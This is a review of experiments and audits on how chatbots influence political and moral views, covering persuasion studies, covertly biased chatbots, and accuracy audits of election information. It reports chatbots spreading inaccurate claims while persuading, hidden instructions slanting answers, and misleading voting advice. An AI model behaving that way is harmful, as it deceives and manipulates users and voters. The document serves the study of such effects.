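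Two experiments on moral dilemmas are relevant here, though their results seem to conflict. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues studied 165 people in Russia with a mean age of 28. Participants rated 18 life-or-death choices, such as pushing one person off a bridge to save five, from "completely unacceptable" to "absolutely necessary". A control group answered alone. In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them. The remaining participants first heard a supposed AI give its answer, either alone or with a sentence or two of justification. The "AI" was a human assistant playing recordings in a synthetic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against the usual moral view.

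Venerina and colleagues conclude that participants conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't, and about as much as to the human group. They measured the average distance between each participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" answers, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. The distance was 1.12 points in the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. But according to the paper, the predicted answers came from the control group, whom nobody had tried to influence. If so, a smaller distance means less conformity, and the result is reversed. Their conclusion would make sense if the predicted answers were instead the scripted ones.

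Other details in the paper don't show which reading is right. The interviews fit the published conclusion, since people who had heard the reasoning AI described it as knowledgeable, while those who had heard the bare one often dismissed it as poorly trained. In the human group, however, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote down privately. If the researchers calculated the distances from the written answers, the human group may have been close to the control group because people privately kept their own views. The paper also describes a simpler measure, the share of dilemmas on which people gave the scripted answer, but reports no group figures for it. The experiment therefore suggests that a short justification changed people's answers by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but it doesn't establish the direction of the change.

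*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), reports an experiment that is easier to interpret. In it, 1,269 US adults with a mean age of 44.5 read advice on the bridge dilemma and then said whether pushing the stranger was right. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor".

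| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, no argument | Moral advisor, with argument | Moral advisor, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% said pushing was right | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |

Reversing ChatGPT's advice changed the share of people in favour of pushing by 43 percentage points when it gave an argument and by 54 when it didn't, so the argument didn't make the advice more influential. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it and justify following it afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than the others did, but found the same words more plausible.

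If Venerina and colleagues are right about the direction of their result, the number of dilemmas might explain why the two experiments' results differ. Participants in the American experiment read one piece of advice, which they could assume was carefully thought out. Those in Russia heard a voice give several disturbing answers in a row without any reasons, so they may have concluded that it was broken.

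### When deference seems most likely

Krügel and colleagues offer the clearest evidence of deference, rather than trust in general. Their chatbot's bare advice swayed people without giving reasons, so its argument cannot have persuaded them. In most of the other experiments, participants could have given a higher rating because they deferred to the chatbot or because they found its answer convincing. Deference is therefore plausible under the conditions below, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

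| Deference seems more likely when... | Tested on political questions? | Tested on students? |
|---|---|---|
| the choice is hard and the chatbot recommends an option | No, on a moral dilemma | No |
| the chatbot gives a clear verdict on a factual claim | Yes, on political headlines | No |
| the answer is balanced or fits the reader's politics | Yes, on six divisive topics | No |
| nobody has told the reader that the chatbot opposes their party | Yes, on economic policy | No |
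| the answer has citations that the reader doesn't inspect | Yes, with no clear effect on several divisive topics | No |
| the answer comes with an explanation | No, on questions with right answers; unclear on moral dilemmas | No |
| the answer carries ChatGPT's name and is easy to verify | No, on sums | Partly; half the sample were students |

"No" in the last column means the researchers didn't study students as a group, though some of the adults were probably at university. No experiment tested school pupils on a contested political question. Krügel and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt for pupils. They could read a chatbot's verdict for or against votes at 16, with or without reasons, and then give their own view. If verdicts without reasons influenced their views as much as verdicts with reasons, that would be good evidence that they were deferring to the chatbot.

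## Experiments on how far chatbots change political views

How much a student trusts an answer doesn't always match how much it changes their mind. To measure changes in opinion, researchers ask people for their views before and after a conversation with a chatbot, or compare them with people who had no such conversation. How well the results apply to ordinary use depends on the chatbot's role in the experiment. In some experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people. In others, they gave it a political lean without telling participants, and in at least one they simply let people use it to look things up.

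### Chatbots under orders to persuade

The largest experiments are reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The model was instructed to persuade participants, who rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid.

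On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. The same average could result from most people moving a little or from a few moving a long way while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show what percentage of people switched sides.

In the British experiments, conversation seems to have persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. The British experiments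 were much larger, so they were better able to detect a difference of 3 points.

A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points, which is still a lot for one short conversation.

### More facts, and more wrong ones

In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points, even though many people worry that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to each user. Model size mattered more, with each tenfold increase in the computing used for training adding about 1.6 points. Later training could matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

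The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction. One recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, is modelled on long doorstep conversations.

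Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is partly a correlation, because the number of claims in each conversation was not randomly assigned, and a prompt that produces more facts may also change other things.

Many of the extra facts were wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the prompt that asked for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training.

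| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (claims × share) | about 1 | about 7 |

Nobody could check 22 claims during a conversation of that length. The professional fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's research took 51 seconds just to find out which institute was behind one website. At that speed, 22 checks would take about 19 minutes.

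But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of generating many factual claims. A student could still come away from such a conversation with seven false beliefs about the voting age.

### Campaign adverts and candidates

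Whether 9 points is a lot depends on how much other kinds of persuasion move people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in an experiment on two American issues: whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

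Chatbots arguing for the lower fees raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots arguing against the higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for an advert. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the advert figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

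Even in the immigration comparison, the chatbot presented more material than the one-minute advert. It typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, far more than anyone can say in a minute. The conversation changed views more than the advert did, but some of that advantage may come from the extra time and material.

All four models in that experiment did better than the adverts. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8). The instruction to use facts, which Chen and colleagues copied from the British experiments, didn't help overall. It cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and the differences for the other three models were small enough to be due to chance. So the link between facts and persuasion may depend on the model. None of the models refused to argue the side it was given.

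In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how chatbots affect voters' choice of candidate. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts. It slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred its candidate and had a larger effect on those who didn't. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

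That is much less than the shifts on policy. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the *Nature* and British experiments often moved opposing voters by 10 points or more, so voters in the American presidential race seem to have been harder to persuade. One likely reason is that nearly everyone already knew a great deal about Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

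Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Some still shifted their views, though people might be more or less guarded if they aren't told the chatbot's purpose.

### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to do something that takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions, including one from the Electoral Reform Society calling for seats in parliament to match how people vote. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling.

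The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an average of 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbots that changed people's opinions the most did not collect the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. The petition researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but the second experiment compared only eight strategies and the first only 15 combinations of model and prompt, too few to rule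 out a moderate correlation.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A student who favours votes at 16 and signs a petition after talking to a chatbot may not have changed their view.

The headline numbers from these experiments look comparable but aren't.

| Experiment | What the number measures | Compared with | Average effect |
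|---|---|---|---|
| UK persuasion experiments | Agreement on a scale of 0 to 100 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Share of people who support the policy | An unrelated video | 20.3 points |
| Petition experiments | Share of people who sign | A neutral conversation | 12.8 and 19.7 points |

Someone who goes from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as one new supporter in Chen and colleagues' measure, but the same shift might be only 10 or 15 points on the British scale. The 20.3 figure therefore doesn't show that American chatbots were twice as persuasive.

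### Chatbots that lean without saying so

Few students will use a chatbot instructed to change their political views. A more realistic worry is a chatbot that favors one side while appearing to inform. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such chatbots by adding hidden instructions to GPT-3.5. They recruited 299 American adults, half Democrats and half Republicans, with a mean age of 39. Each participant talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that it might be biased.

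In one task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. This is close to how a student approaches an unfamiliar subject. About 81% of participants opened by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. On topics conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot shifted in the liberal direction.

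The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on the topics liberals usually favour because the neutral chatbot, which nobody had told to lean either way, had already moved people in both parties in the liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this happened because people had no party line to follow on such little-known issues.

In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed the chatbot their plan, read its feedback and then settled the budget. Democrats advised by the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 points on average and raised veterans' by 5.5. Republicans advised by the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. In this task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. The wording of a school assignment could make a similar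 difference, since "find out what a covenant marriage is" invites factual questions, while "decide how the city should spend its money" invites students to ask what the chatbot would choose.

Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, but this doesn't show that teaching students about AI would help, because Fisher and colleagues didn't assign anyone to learn about it. People who know about AI may differ in other ways, and people who say they know about it may just be confident. The hidden instructions also made the chatbots more biased than those a student would normally use. The neutral version refused to take a side on 76% of the statements in a political quiz, while the liberal version never refused.

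An answer can also be slanted through the values it appeals to. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 American adults discuss defence spending with one of three versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. All three had the same accurate budget facts. One framed them in favour of lower spending, for example by stressing what the money could do for schools and healthcare, another framed them in favour of higher spending, and the third was neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after at least six exchanges.

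On average, people's preferences followed the framing, but some moved the other way. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, that over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, and that these people hardened their original positions. They call this a backfire effect, and acknowledge that large studies of factual corrections have found such effects to be rare.

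A group's average can rise even when most of its members lower their answers. If 55 of 100 liberals lowered their preferred spending by one point and the other 45 raised it by two, the average would rise by 0.35 points, and the chatbot would seem to have persuaded the group.

The backfire result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Some people will change an answer on an eight-point scale for no particular reason, so the shares matter only in comparison with how many moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot. About 35% of the 514 people recruited also did not finish, and those who stayed for six exchanges with a chatbot they disagreed with may have been unusually keen to argue. Fisher and colleagues' participants moved towards chatbots from the other side, but mostly on subjects they had thought little about, whereas many Americans already have a view on the military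 budget.

### People who just want information

The experiment closest to how students ordinarily use chatbots was not designed to persuade. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 1,147 UK residents researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used a search engine and others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. Before and after the research, everyone rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects, so the two they hadn't researched served as a comparison. The research took 18 or 20 minutes on average, about as long as a student might spend on a piece of homework.

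After doing research, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less. Chatbot users improved about as much as people using search, and they finished slightly faster. On the scale used in the analysis, research improved people's ability to separate true statements from false ones by 0.26, and chatbot users improved by 0.02 more than search users. The plausible range for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, which is wider than the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbots could therefore still be somewhat better or somewhat worse than search engines at helping people judge the statements, and a shortfall of 0.09 would be about a third of the 0.26 improvement.

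After researching a subject, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The shift was nearly the same whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. Without the search group, it might have looked as if the chatbot had pushed people to the left. More likely, something common to both methods changed their views, perhaps the facts they found or the kind of pages and text that exist on these subjects. Chatbots could still be biased, since search results could lean the same way.

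In a follow-up with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the results compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the experiments in which chatbots persuaded tens of thousands of people, but shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. Participants had a research task, so they may also have ignored the chatbot's opinions and taken the facts they needed.

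The comparison is already partly dated because these chatbots couldn't search the web, as many now can, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. A student today would find it hard to use AI and web search separately.

The same researchers ran a survey just after the 2024 general election. Among respondents who had used chatbots for political information, 87% found them accurate and 47% said the chatbots had influenced their perspective. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so the true share who were influenced could be higher or lower.

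### What a changed opinion can't show

Ruth deferred to the chatbot on whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote, while Owen found its reasons persuasive. Nearly all the experiments above would record the same effect for both students. A larger sample would measure that effect more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether deference or persuasion had produced it.

The finding about facts seems to favour Owen's route. In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were also the ones people said they learned most from, with a correlation of about 0.86. But this measured whether people felt they had learned something, and a confident false statistic can produce that feeling as well as a true one. People in the most persuasive conversations also took about 22 claims on the chatbot's word, so they may have judged the argument for themselves while deferring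 to the chatbot on every claim behind it. Howell sees nothing wrong with that if the source is reliable on facts, but nearly a third of the claims here were wrong.

In the defence-spending experiment, every version of the chatbot had the same facts, so differences in information can't explain why some people's views moved with the framing. These people might have thought it over and come to care more about schools than about the army, which would be persuasion. Or they might have taken the chatbot's emphasis as a hint about the right answer, which would be closer to deference.

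A view that lasts a month doesn't necessarily rest on reasons either. People can hold a borrowed opinion for years if nothing challenges it, and Owen could forget the Austrian turnout figures within a week.

Testing knowledge and opinion in the same people would help show whether views change because people learn facts. The UK knowledge study tested both, and both changed, but this doesn't show that the facts caused the change in views. If the people who learned the most true facts about immigration were also the ones whose views on it changed, learning would be the better explanation. If views changed just as much among people who had learned nothing, it would be hard to attribute the change to learning. Even a change that came from learning might not be an improvement, since a chatbot could teach true facts that all favour one side.

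### Age, education and trust

These experiments offer little sign that some groups of adults are much easier to persuade than others, but they didn't test this well. In the UK persuasion study, reweighting the sample to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and education levels left the main results almost unchanged. Reweighting would probably have changed them if, say, the sample had far too many graduates, and graduates were immune while everyone else was highly persuadable, but it could easily miss smaller differences. Fisher and colleagues added demographic variables to their analysis one at a time, and none made a significant difference. However, with only about 50 people for each combination of party and chatbot, they could have missed a sizeable one.

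Trust in AI is even harder to assess. The closest measure in these experiments is Fisher and colleagues' question about knowledge of AI, but knowing a lot about chatbots can lead someone to trust them either more or less.

These experiments provide no direct evidence about people under 18. The UK persuasion and petition experiments recruited adults, as did Fisher and colleagues. Wise and colleagues also recruited adults, the youngest of whom was 19. The main results do not separate students from other adults.

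Chatbots may have larger effects on 17-year-olds, who have had less time to form opinions and have heard fewer of the arguments. Research on little-known candidates supports this. But when Fisher and colleagues looked only at people who had known nothing about a topic beforehand, the results were much the same as for everyone, so ignorance of a subject may not make people as easy to sway as expected.

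Students' schoolwork could matter more than their age. Both groups of British researchers paid their participants. The persuasion researchers say it is unclear how far people would keep up such demanding political discussions outside a survey, and the petition researchers say this kind of engagement may be difficult to scale up. Students with an essay due on the voting age have a reason to keep asking questions even without being paid, and may do so for longer than nine minutes.

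## Audits of chatbot answers on political questions

Chatbots instructed to persuade can get many facts wrong. To estimate how accurate ordinary answers are, researchers run audits, in which they ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with an answer key. Because each question needs a correct answer, most political audits cover voting rules or false news stories, and few cover questions like whether the voting age should be lowered to 16. Audits are still useful to a student asking that question, because the chatbot's answer will include factual claims.

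### False stories

In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one leading question that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

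An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the other quarter includes answers that were partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. In the sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. A student who stopped reading before then would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable source without that caveat.

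Chatbots also failed less often than search engines, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either, though Google's were much better than Bing's.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, ran a larger test in June 2026. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put leading questions about disputed election claims to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The models refuted 91% of the claims in English and endorsed about 1%. They did best on past fraud allegations that journalists had investigated. Five of the six failed to refute a vaguer claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's postal votes) in North Carolina.

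This pattern is a problem for fact-checking, the most common political use of chatbots in the survey by Yousefi and colleagues. Students are most likely to want to check a claim that appeared that morning, before any fact-checker has written about it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also warns about this problem with breaking news and advises caution when using chatbots to verify political claims.

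### Voting rules

States United, an American organisation that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error in September and October 2025, and none did in January and February 2026.

Some of that improvement is real, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The second covered three states instead of six and used a different set of questions. Google also switched partway through to showing only lists of links for many election questions. At least 79 of the 402 second-round answers were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong.

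Many of the accurate answers were also incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers.

De la Fuente and her colleagues asked harder questions. They asked 15 about each of ten states, chosen partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, ranging from 61% for Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, mostly because answers left out details. Students who ask in a language other than English may therefore get a less complete answer without knowing it.

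Nearly all the models made some of the same mistakes. In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. A student who checked one chatbot's answer against another's, as many of CNTI's interviewees did, would probably have found the same wrong deadline in both.

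Chatbots answered narrow questions better than broad ones. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their postal ballot, but officials can count a ballot without the digits by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked more general questions about postal voting, only 4 of 36 did.

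Errors were still common just before the American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a study, done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, of seven AI products. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

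### Scotland and Wales

British audits before the elections of May 2026 found similar problems. The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the Scottish vote. It asked each service 75 questions, according to Robinson's *The New Election Threat*. Local Government Lawyer reports that about 34% of answers contained factual errors. The errors included the wrong election date, wrong advice about whether voters needed identification, a candidate who didn't exist and an invented expenses scandal. The average may not reflect the reliability of any one service, because results varied a lot between services and Replika is designed as a companion, not a reference tool.

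Days before the Welsh election, BBC Wales tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Copilot. Several gave inaccurate and confusing answers to voters' questions, according to *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026), an article by the Christian campaigning charity CARE.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers a wider range of subjects. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and closely examined the answers to 22 of the questions, on topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods in circulation. But several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could easily make this mistake about the voting age, since a 16-year-old can vote in local elections in Cardiff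 but not in Bristol.

### Why the scores differ so much

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with much worse results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections failed. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

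| Audit | When | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Sept–Oct 2025 | A factual error | 7–8% |
| States United | Jan–Feb 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| Demos | March 2026 | A factual error | 34% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | A factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
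| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | The same, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how a failure is defined. Forum AI's two figures come from the same answers, as do the two from the June audit. The rate also depended on the definition in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists scored about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers, problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, so the 45% does not mean that nearly half the answers were false.

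Longer answers also have more chances to include an unsupported claim. NPR cites research which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. States United cites another study that found unsupported statements in 37% to 56% of answers. Both findings can be right, because if one claim in nine is unsupported, an answer with five claims has a 1 − (8/9)^5, or about 45%, chance of including at least one. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. In the research that counted claims, most of the unsupported ones only lacked a citation.

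The choice of questions also affects the measured error rate. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, notes that the October study's error rate was 13.9% for voting procedures but 5.1% across all its questions. A question about when an election takes place is easier to answer than one about what happens to a ballot with the wrong date on the envelope.

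The date is harder to interpret. Models improve, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones since June, but rules also change as an election approaches, which can make the questions harder. The table shows no steady fall in errors during 2026.

Finally, some auditors test a model through the developer interface (API), which may lack the instructions and safeguards of the public app. OpenAI and Google raised this objection to an earlier test by Full Fact. The objection is fair and applies to five of the six models in the June audit, but not to the test by NPR and NewsGuard, who typed their questions into the chatbots.

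### What the links are worth

Students tend to trust an answer more when it has links, and the results of the June audit partly justify this. Only a third of the answers without citations were accurate and complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. Otherwise, the number of links was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources and Gemini the most, yet they were the two most accurate models. GPT-5.5 took 95% of its citations from government sites, compared with 38% for Gemini.

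The models mostly cited good sources on voting rules. Across all six models, 60% of citations were to government sites and about 25% to civic non-profits. On disputed claims, the models relied more on news media, and a fifth of Muse Spark's citations were to social media, nearly all on platforms Meta owns. States United found that 12% of links went to Wikipedia, which dominated answers about candidates.

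These figures come from questions with an official answer. Government sites can't settle whether 16-year-olds should vote, so a chatbot has to choose its sources from among campaign groups, think tanks and academics. The audits provide little evidence of how well it does this.

### Balance on contested subjects

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of balance. In 2025, experts in 15 countries put short, neutral questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The 30 topics included immigration in the UK, secularism in France and caste in India. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

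Here, an answer is neutral if its wording avoids advocacy, and balanced if it covers the relevant sides fairly. The chatbots did better on neutrality than on balance. Average neutrality scores ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 by country, with the UK highest, while balance scores were as low as 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. In France, answers about political extremism often focused on the far right and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach.

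A calm tone is weak evidence that an answer has covered every side, because a student can notice partisan language but can't notice an omission without already knowing the subject. On British immigration, for example, many answers described the points-based visa system, but fewer gave details of the abandoned plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. A student could read an answer without those details, find nothing objectionable in it and miss one of the main arguments of recent years.

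### Advice on how to vote

Researchers can score a chatbot's voting advice, which is unusual for a judgement that depends on values. If they give the chatbot a list of opinions that exactly matches one party's positions, they know which party it should name.

*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, describes tests of the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March, before Hungary's 2026 election. Researchers gave each chatbot the positions of the governing party, Fidesz, or its main challenger, Tisza, and asked for voting advice ten times per profile. With the Fidesz profile, Gemini identified Fidesz every time and ChatGPT did so five times. With the Tisza profile, Gemini identified Tisza once and ChatGPT never did. In half of its answers, ChatGPT instead named the Democratic Coalition, a small party, as the closest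 match.

Old information is a more likely cause of this than favouritism towards the government, though the effect on a voter would be the same. Tisza became prominent only in 2024, and every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that weren't running in 2026.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT for a percentage match with each party. When given the same Fidesz profile twice, it put the match with one party at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in the other. A voting advice website would give the same score both times because it applies a formula.

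The Dutch data protection authority found a different distortion in October 2025. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025) reports that the chatbots the authority tested named either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match in more than 56% of cases. Several other parties hardly ever came up, even when the voter's opinions matched theirs perfectly.

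Even when working from the voter's own values, these chatbots often picked the wrong party. Many chatbots still give voting advice. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots NPR tested produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed.

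### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. The models they tested are now out of date, but the methods show what a company means when it calls a chatbot even-handed.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair setting the same task from opposite sides. On the voting age, for example, one request might be for an essay arguing that votes at 16 would strengthen democracy, and the other for an essay arguing that they would weaken it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and well argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of pairs, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

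A separate score measured how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view, and Sonnet 4.5 scored only 28%. So a chatbot can be even-handed in how well it argues each side and still give each student a one-sided essay. A supporter and an opponent of votes at 16 would get equally good arguments for the position they asked about, but most of the time neither would see the other's.

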